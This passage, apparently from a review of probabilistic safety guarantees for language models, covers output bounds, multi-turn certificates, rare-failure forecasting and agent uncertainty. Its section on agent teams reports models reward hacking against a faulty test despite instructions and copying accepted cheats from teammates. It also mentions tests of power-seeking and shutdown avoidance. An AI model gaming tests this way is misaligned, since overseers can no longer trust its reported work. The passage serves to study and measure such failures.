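A fixed limit on the ratio would give a useful bound on the total probability of forbidden replies. If the limit is 1,000 for the whole reply and there is one try, that total is at most 1,000 times the guide's probability of writing forbidden text. The guide has no prompt, so a tester can estimate its probability by sampling. If three million samples contained no forbidden text, the tester could be 95% confident that the guide's probability is below one in a million, and therefore that the total is below 0.1% for every prompt. But in the example above, the ratio for medical replies doubles with each token, so the program would reject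 any medical reply longer than nine tokens.

### Why the guide suits narrow services

A guide that never receives the question can't check whether a reply fits it. In an example from Emde and colleagues, "Once a year" is a good answer to a question about tax returns but a terrible one to a question about how often to shower. At the skin clinic, "Your mole is harmless" is ordinary medical text whatever the mole looks like. VALID can keep a chatbot on its subject, but Emde and colleagues doubt that it can align the model, partly because a small guide may not distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings.

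A general assistant's permitted text would cover almost every subject. A guide trained on all of it would give many forbidden replies a higher probability, which weakens the bound. Good replies from a general assistant also depend heavily on the prompt. For example, a summary of a patient's letter that includes her name and appointment dates is likely given the letter but extremely unlikely without it. Its ratio is therefore high, and the program may well reject it.

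### Adding up the replies to one prompt

*BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) bounds the total probability that a model's reply to a single prompt will break a rule. It searches the tree of possible replies, starting with the most probable ones.

In BEAVER's toy example, a user asks for a command that lists files. The rule forbids commands that delete files, change permissions or open the password file. One run of the model gives the probability of each possible first token, including 0.60 for "ls" (list), 0.15 for "echo" (print) and 0.12 for "rm" (delete). BEAVER repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished text and checks finished replies against the rule. After eight runs of the model, it has found three finished replies that follow the rule, with probabilities of 0.30, 0.18 and 0.10, and one that breaks it, with probability 0.09. The probability that the model follows the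 rule is therefore between 0.58 and 0.91. The gap of 0.33 is the total probability of the texts that the search has not resolved.

In this example, later text can't undo a forbidden command, so the program can also count "rm" as a violation as soon as it appears. With these early checks, the upper bound falls to 0.83 after only five runs. Suresh and colleagues prove that, among methods that extend one text per run, always extending the most probable text reaches any given precision in the fewest runs.

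The first version of BEAVER required rules whose violation later text cannot undo. "Never reveal a patient's address" qualifies, but "advise the patient to see a doctor" does not, because a good reply may not contain the advice until later. The revised version accepts any deterministic program that gives a verdict on the finished reply, such as a word list, a code checker or a classifier with a fixed threshold. The bounds then apply to that program's verdicts, even when they are wrong.

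In the revised experiments, Suresh and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts per task. They called a prompt risky if the probability of breaking the rule was provably above 10%, safe if it was provably below 10%, and open if the bounds could not settle the question. The table shows the number of prompts in each group for two of the tasks:

| Model | Insecure code: risky | Safe | Open | Toxic text: risky | Safe | Open |
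|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 | 54 | 143 | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 | 57 | 146 | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 | 19 | 161 | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 | 59 | 124 | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 | 25 | 120 | 279 | 1 | 20 |

"Safe" is a low standard here, since the model may still break the rule in almost one reply in ten. A model's rank depends on the task. Qwen3-4B had the fewest risky prompts for toxic text but was close to Gemma on insecure code.

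Suresh and colleagues compared BEAVER with a sampling method that also gives guaranteed bounds, by adding up the exact probabilities of the distinct replies it draws. On toxic text, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts with less than a quarter of the computation. Ordinary sampling with a confidence interval would have been a stronger competitor. If 7 of 10 sampled replies are toxic, the 95% interval for the true rate starts at 35%, far above the 10% threshold. Ten replies of 32 tokens take at most 320 runs of the model, while BEAVER averaged 447 to 595 runs on the three models for which most prompts were risky. For risky prompts, BEAVER's main advantage is that its bounds have no sampling error.

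BEAVER requires the model's next-token probabilities, so outsiders can't apply it to a model they reach only through a company's interface. Its bounds also assume sampling at temperature 1, and the tests limited replies to 16 or 32 tokens. It handles longer replies poorly because, for code and toxic text, the search ignored any text with a probability below 0.001. If each token has a probability of 0.9, every text falls below that level after 66 tokens, so BEAVER could not confirm that any 300-word reply follows the rule, though it could still find openings that break the rule.

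Models that reason before answering add to this difficulty, because a bound for the prompt would have to cover every possible chain of reasoning. Suresh and colleagues instead sampled chains and bounded the probability of a bad answer after each one. In tests of two reasoning models, some chains led to more than a 10% chance of insecure code in the final answer even though the code drafted in the chain had passed the security check. This happened with 22% of the chains that passed for one model and 49% for the other.

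### From one prompt to a distribution of prompts

To extend their results beyond single prompts, Suresh and colleagues drew the 300 prompts for each task at random. Each prompt combined a basic request with an adversarial system prompt, a set of instructions that precedes the conversation. They computed a Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a proportion. For example, if 150 of 300 prompts are risky, the 95% interval for the share of risky prompts in the whole distribution is about 44% to 56%.

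The third task tested whether models reveal private email addresses. Each prompt listed five people with their addresses, all from the same email domain as the target's, and then gave the target's name. A reply counted as a leak if it contained any of 3,294 addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of a company's emails. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in this distribution were risky for each of the five models. The evidence that the models had memorized these addresses is weaker, because a model might guess an address from the pattern in the examples or repeat one of them.

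*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for describing prompt distributions. A Lumos program defines a graph whose nodes might be questions, medical facts or objects on a road. It samples some of the nodes, inserts them into a prompt template, sends the prompt to the model and has a judge score the reply. After a set number of repetitions, it computes a confidence interval, for instance by the Clopper–Pearson method.

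One set of programs tests models that answer questions about images. A simulator draws a road scene, and the model answers whether the car must stop or can turn right. With 200 scenes per test and 95% confidence, Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on right turns was between 78% and 88% in clear weather, but only 3% to 10% in heavy rain. The road was always clear for the turn, so the correct answer was always "yes" and the errors were needlessly cautious, not unsafe as Chaudhary and colleagues describe them. A model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. The braking test gives better evidence of danger. The other model, Llava, was correct only 19% to 30% of the time in clear weather, and in one case it advised driving on toward a visible barrier.

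### Who chooses the distribution?

A Clopper–Pearson interval requires i.i.d. observations. Lumos starts every repetition from the same state with new random numbers. If the tools it calls, including the judge, don't carry information between repetitions or change during the test, the i.i.d. assumption holds because the tester wrote the program that draws the prompts.

The result therefore depends on the tester's choices. In the braking test, a model that always answers "no need to stop" is right only when the road is empty, so it would score about 90% if the tester made 90% of the roads empty and about 10% if the tester put a barrier on 90% of them. Each interval would be valid for its own distribution of scenes.

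Like Angell and colleagues' forecasts, a good result on the chosen distribution does not cover an adversary, who can find one prompt that usually causes a failure and send it repeatedly. Evidence of failure carries over to real use more easily, because if at least 42% of the prompts in some distribution are risky, anyone who can run the model can use those prompts.

The tester also chooses how the model generates its replies. Chaudhary and colleagues used BEAVER inside Lumos to bound the probability that a model keeps an email address private, averaged over prompts. Across ten distributions, the average interval was 52% to 76% for Qwen3-4B and 39% to 90% for Llama-3.2-3B. When they sampled one reply per prompt instead, the interval was 94% to 99% for both models. With the same generation settings, both methods measure the chance that a random reply to a random prompt is private, so their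 results should agree. Chaudhary and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' default settings for generating text. If they are right, BEAVER's figures greatly overstate how often these models leak addresses in ordinary use.

### What each guarantee covers

| Method | Prompts | Replies | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALID | Every prompt | One string at a time | The total probability of all forbidden strings |
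| BEAVER on one prompt | That prompt only | All replies up to a length limit | Texts too improbable to search, and every other prompt |
| BEAVER on sampled prompts | A distribution the tester chose | All replies up to a length limit | Sampling error, and prompts from other distributions |
| Lumos with sampled replies | A distribution the tester chose | One random reply per prompt or conversation | Sampling error, the judge's mistakes, and prompts from other distributions |

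If a program can check a rule, the operator can cover every prompt more simply by running the check on each finished reply and withholding those that fail. No prompt can then make the service display one of the 3,294 addresses in a form that the check recognizes. This doesn't work once a developer has published a model's weights, because users can remove the filter. Suresh and colleagues consider BEAVER most necessary in that case.

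## What does a guarantee per response say about a long conversation or task?

Nearly all the guarantees so far cover one prompt or one reply, but a patient may exchange fifty messages with the clinic's chatbot. Suppose each reply is safe with probability at least 0.95, whatever came before it. The probability that ten replies are all safe is then at least 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. The bound falls to about 0.36 for twenty replies and 0.08 for fifty. In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) calculate that an operator who wants 90% safety for the whole conversation could allow only two turns.

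### When the product is right

The bound is exact for a chatbot without memory, in which every turn is a fresh draw with a 95% chance of being safe. The chance that all ten turns of a conversation are safe is then 60%, and no better proof can raise it. The bound is pessimistic if the 95% figure applies only to the worst turns. If one turn in ten is 95% safe and the other nine are 99.9% safe, the chance that all ten are safe is 94%. An adversary who can cause the worst case at every turn lowers this to 60%.

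The lower bound of 0.60 holds only if the guarantee applies to each turn whatever came before it. Most of the guarantees in earlier sections are averages. With an average of 95% per turn, the chance of ten turns without an error can be anywhere from 50% to 95%, depending on how the errors overlap, as with a guard's repeated checks of one reply.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the formula for two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ:

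P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) ).

If two steps each succeed with probability 0.95, the probability that both succeed is 0.903 if they are independent and 0.926 if their correlation is 0.5. Dependence also means that multiplying calibrated confidences for each step can give a miscalibrated confidence for the whole task. Suppose two steps each succeed half the time, and the agent always reports a confidence of 0.5, which is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying gives 0.25 for the whole task. The true probability is 0.5 if both steps succeed when the same coin lands heads, and 0 if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails.

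Lin and colleagues tested two models as agents that carry out tasks step by step in a simulated household. Errors at different steps were positively correlated for both models, and beyond the first few steps, multiplying the per-step success rates understated how often agents had made no error. In chains of questions, they found a positive correlation in only one of four conditions, and it was barely distinguishable from zero.

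Multiplying the success probabilities of each step also assumes that one failure ruins the whole conversation or task. That is reasonable if the aim is that no harmful reply ever appears, since the user will already have read it. But an agent that can retry a failed search may still finish its task, so the product can be far below its actual chance of success.

### Certificates for whole conversations

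Liu and colleagues improve on the simple product by grouping similar points in conversations into "modes". A program converts the conversation so far into a vector, and a cluster of nearby vectors forms a mode. One lower bound applies to turns that stay within a mode and another to turns that move to a different one. If the modes don't overlap, the bound for the whole conversation is the product of the bounds for each turn along the worst possible sequence of modes.

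In their example, a conversation has 20 turns and changes mode three times. Each turn within a mode has at least a 98% chance of being safe, and each change of mode has at least a 70% chance. The probability that the whole conversation is safe is therefore at least 0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³ = 0.243, compared with 0.9²⁰ = 0.122 from a simple product that uses 90% for every turn.

The numbers in this comparison are inconsistent, because 0.9 is supposed to be the lowest safety of any turn, yet turns that change mode can be only 70% safe. With 0.7 as the lowest value, the simple product would be 0.0008. If changes of mode were instead at least 90% safe, the bound with modes would be 0.52. Modes improve the bound either way, but only because the example limits changes to three. An adversary who can change the mode at every turn lowers the bound to 0.7²⁰, the same 0.0008.

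The other idea is safety persistence, which depends on the margin, the distance between the conversation's vector and the unsafe region. A system has persistence at level β if, from every safe state and against every permitted adversary, the probability that the next state is safe and keeps a fixed share of the margin is at least β. Liu and colleagues prove that k turns are then safe with probability at least βᵏ, and present this as an improvement whenever β is larger than p, the worst-case probability that a turn is safe.

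By the paper's definition, β can't be larger than p, because a turn that is safe and keeps its margin is also a safe turn. So βᵏ is never better than pᵏ. In one of the paper's examples, β = 0.98 allows five turns at a 90% target, while p = 0.9 allows one. But if β is 0.98, p must be at least 0.98, so pᵏ also allows five.

In the experiments, β is estimated by sampling. For LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the estimate is 0.79 and the worst-case value is 0.78. A sampled estimate can exceed a worst-case bound, but the formula no longer gives a worst-case guarantee when it uses that estimate.

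A third formula combines modes and persistence. It multiplies the bound from modes by β once for every change of mode, so the result can't be higher than the bound from modes alone. But for LLaMA-2 over five turns, the reported values are 0.36 for the combination and 0.34 for modes alone. The published formulas could not have produced both values from the same inputs.

The test covered six models from 2023 and 2024. The table shows the reported bounds next to the share of 100 conversations that stayed safe under the stronger of two attacks:

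| Model | Simple product, 5 turns | Reported bound, 5 turns | Measured, 5 turns | Reported bound, 10 turns | Measured, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.55 | 78% | 0.32 | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.42 | 0.51 | 74% | 0.28 | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.35 | 0.44 | 65% | 0.22 | 49% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.33 | 0.40 | 62% | 0.18 | 45% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.29 | 0.36 | 55% | 0.13 | 38% |
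| Vicuna-7B | 0.22 | 0.28 | 46% | 0.08 | 30% |

Measured safety was always above the reported bound. This is weak support for the bounds, because any low enough bound would pass, and a particular attack may not be the worst one. The measurements are also less precise than Liu and colleagues state. They give a margin of at most 5 percentage points, but for 55 safe conversations out of 100, the exact 95% interval runs from about 45% to 65%.

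The proof covers only an adversary who changes up to five characters of a prescribed message at each turn. The attack in the table went well beyond that, so the guarantee doesn't cover it, nor does it cover a patient who asks the same thing in other words. Liu and colleagues note that the framework could use a certificate for changes of meaning at each turn. Nobody has one yet, and the single-turn certificates for text cover only a few tokens.

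### When acceptable answers add up

A conversation can do harm even if every reply in it is acceptable. Suppose the clinic's chatbot gives out anonymous totals. On Monday it reports 12 melanoma diagnoses this month, and on Tuesday it reports 13. Neither total identifies anyone on its own, but a person who knows that Anna Berg was the only patient to get a result in between learns that she has melanoma. A judge that reads one reply at a time gives both replies a perfect score, so multiplying the scores does not reveal the harm.

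Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, therefore measure what a person can infer from all the answers together. They take a question whose answer should stay secret and compare the person's belief in the correct answer before and after the conversation:

leakage = p_after × log( p_after / p_before ).

If the person's belief in the answer rises from 10% to 90%, the leakage is 1.98. If it rises from 0.1% to 0.9%, the ratio is the same but the leakage is only 0.02, because the person still has almost no idea of the answer.

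Glukhov and colleagues propose limiting the expected leakage over a whole series of exchanges. A program can do this by returning empty replies at random, more often when the possible leakage is larger. The limit holds for a fixed number of questions, and they prove that it makes the program less useful. Honest and dishonest users can benefit from the same facts, so withholding the clinic's monthly totals from a dishonest user would also withhold them from a public health researcher.

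The clinic would have to make this trade-off with little information. To compute the leakage, it needs a list of secret questions and an estimate of what the person already knows. Relying on such a list brings back the closed-world assumption, which fails here because nobody can list every inference that might hurt a patient. The limit also excludes what the person learns from other sources.

A less ambitious approach is to consider a user's earlier messages when judging the latest one. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that detectors that check single inputs and outputs struggle with harm spread over several requests, and that detection improved when the detector tracked the user's history. This approach rightly examines the series of requests, but it doesn't bound the total harm.

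### Rare failures over millions of queries

The risk from each response accumulates across a large service even if no conversation is long. If a service receives a million queries a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, there is a 63% chance of at least one harmful reply on any given day. A test with 1,000 queries would almost certainly find no harmful replies.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from small tests. For each test query, they estimate the probability that a random reply shows the unwanted behavior. They then study how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. Let Q(n) be the level that one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions and large n,

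−log Q(n) = C × n⁻ˢ,

where C and s are constants. Jones and colleagues fit them to the ten riskiest test queries.

Suppose one query in 100 has a risk above 10⁻⁴ and one in 1,000 has a risk above 10⁻³. Going from 100 to 1,000 queries reduces the size of the exponent by a quarter, from 4 to 3. Under the formula, each further tenfold increase reduces it by another quarter, to 2.25 and then 1.69. The forecast risk is therefore 0.6% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 2% for the worst of 100,000.

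They tested this on two Claude models and the corresponding base models, using requests for information about 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that fits a bell curve to all the test queries instead of using the riskiest ones.

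However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful text because this was faster. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test that sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. In that test, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about when the highest risk would exceed one half. Sampling whole replies takes a lot of computation, and they suggested importance sampling to reduce it. Angell and colleagues later used importance sampling with their deliberately unsafe models, and needed only 5% of the usual samples to estimate how often models flatter users or make things up.

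In another test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under 100,000 different system prompts. On single questions, the method's forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell-curve forecast. Nobody in this test was trying to provoke the model, so the method isn't limited to attacks.

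These forecasts, like those of Angell and colleagues, assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, so they do not cover users who adapt their wording to the model. The largest extrapolation was by a factor of 1,000. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones requires a factor of a million, and Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far but have not shown that it does. Messages in the same conversation also aren't independent draws. A developer could treat each conversation as one query, but would then need test conversations in which a realistic user reacts to the model's replies.

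### When failures spread between agents

Companies increasingly run language models in teams, where each agent reads the others' work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether cheating spreads in such teams. The agents received programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code failed it. They were told not to write code just to satisfy that test, and to report a task they could not complete as specified.

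Among agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, 7% cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated if they saw a teammate's cheat that an automatic check had labeled "accepted", compared with 4% if they saw only honest work.

Rates measured on single agents are of little use when agents can see what the others do. If five agents each cheat 7% of the time independently, all five cheat in one case out of about 600,000. If the first cheats 7% of the time and each of the other four follows 94% of the time after seeing a cheat accepted, all five cheat in 5.5% of cases. A condition that holds "whatever came before" would have to cover contexts that contain other agents' misconduct, which tests of single agents leave out. Using several agents to check one another or to vote has the same weakness, since it relies on their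 errors being different.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbors, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some of this gap could arise because cheating was more common on some problems or in later rounds. The experiments that changed only the record are better evidence of causation. In one, a single accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%.

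How far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task and the model. On a second problem in the networks, all 3,055 submissions followed the rule despite the planted cheater. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model more prone to copying cheats than a GPT model, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

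A guard that checks one output at a time can reject almost every cheat and still not stop cheating from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, an excellent result for such a guard. But the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it there cheated too. A warning from an honest teammate helped more if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, compared with 82% when the record listed the cheat as accepted.

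The effect also carried over to new work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, even though the record for that problem was empty. Among agents whose first record had been empty, 32% did. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%, so starting from a clean context removed most of the difference.

These results all come from programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* provides some evidence from real use. Unwanted behavior seems to have spread through a group of OpenAI agents that found a shared message board. The strength of the effect is unclear because the agents probably found the board only when they were already looking for ways to cheat.

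### What uncertainty means for an agent

Without a guarantee for the whole task, an operator would at least like a warning when an agent is likely to fail. The usual theory divides uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model doesn't know and can be reduced with more data, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data and can't be reduced. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position* that this division doesn't work for agents that talk to people.

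Researchers disagree on how to define epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty even in simple cases. Suppose a model has narrowed a coin's behavior to two equally likely possibilities: it always lands heads or it always lands tails. One common definition puts epistemic uncertainty at its maximum because the two possibilities predict opposite results, while another puts it near its minimum because only two possibilities remain. The two kinds of uncertainty are also hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a study of image classifiers in which estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

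A more basic problem is that, in a conversation, whether uncertainty is reducible depends on whether the program can ask questions and whether the user can answer them. Suppose a patient writes "Is this normal?" without saying what "this" is. The ambiguity is irreducible for a program that must answer at once, but a chatbot can reduce it by asking her. If she doesn't know how long she has had the mole, asking won't help, and that uncertainty is irreducible even for the chatbot. Kirchhof and colleagues therefore want research on missing information in requests, follow-up questions, and ways to express uncertainty in words, such as naming the possible answers and what would decide between them.

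Oh and colleagues offer a formal framework. They describe a task as a series of turns, each with an action by the agent and an observation, such as a user's answer or a database result. If entropy is the measure of uncertainty, the total is a sum:

U(task) = U(request) + Σ [ U(action | history) + U(observation | action, history) ].

The formula includes the user and the tools, which methods for single answers leave out. But its total never falls from one turn to the next, and it is not the probability of failure. Suppose patients are equally likely to want any of five weekdays. If a chatbot asks a patient which day she prefers, the total rises by 2.3 bits because the chatbot can't predict her answer. If it always books Monday without asking, the total doesn't rise, although the booking is wrong for four patients in five. Oh and colleagues recognize that information gathered along the way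 should lower uncertainty, and list how to model this as an open problem.

They also tested existing measures on simulated customer service, with GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 as the agents. The measures were the probabilities of the agent's tokens, the entropy of those probabilities, and the agent's stated confidence, each averaged over the task. The AUROCs for telling successful tasks from failed ones ranged from 0.47 to 0.69, and several of the twelve were close to chance.

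Lin and colleagues compared confidence estimates at several points along tasks of up to 50 steps, using four models. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far. This is likely because the step count itself indicates difficulty, since easy tasks finish early and those still running at step 40 are mostly hard.

Lin and colleagues also found that a single calibration score for all steps can hide overconfidence late in a task, much as good calibration over all tokens can hide overconfidence about names and dates. They therefore recommend scoring each stage separately and reporting how many tasks reached it, since estimates for late stages rest on few cases.

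### Asking before acting

An agent needs more than an accurate probability of failure to decide what to do. Oh and colleagues use the example of an agent that books flights. Early in the conversation, uncertainty about dates or budget is a reason to ask, and once the user has settled these points, the agent can book. Asking about everything would waste the user's time, but a booking made too early may be expensive to undo.

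Lin and colleagues adopt a measure for this decision, the expected benefit of stepping in:

A = E[ utility if someone intervenes now ] − E[ utility if the agent continues ].

An intervention can be a question to the user, a human check or a halt. Its value depends on whether the error can be undone. Opening the wrong file is easy to reverse, but sending an email to the wrong person is not.

Suppose the clinic's chatbot has a 10% chance of having misunderstood a patient, and asking her a question that would settle the matter causes half a point of inconvenience. If the chatbot is about to book an appointment that she can easily move, a mistake does 1 point of harm, so asking has a value of 0.1 × 1 − 0.5 = −0.4. If it is about to send out test results, a mistake does 100 points of harm, and asking has a value of 9.5. The chatbot should ask about the appointment only if its risk of error is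 above 50%, and about the test results whenever the risk is above 0.5%. To be 95% confident that the error rate in a group of similar cases is below 0.5%, the clinic would need about 600 independent test cases without an error. If the chatbot instead asked whenever its confidence fell below 80%, it would interrupt too many bookings and send out far too many test results unchecked.
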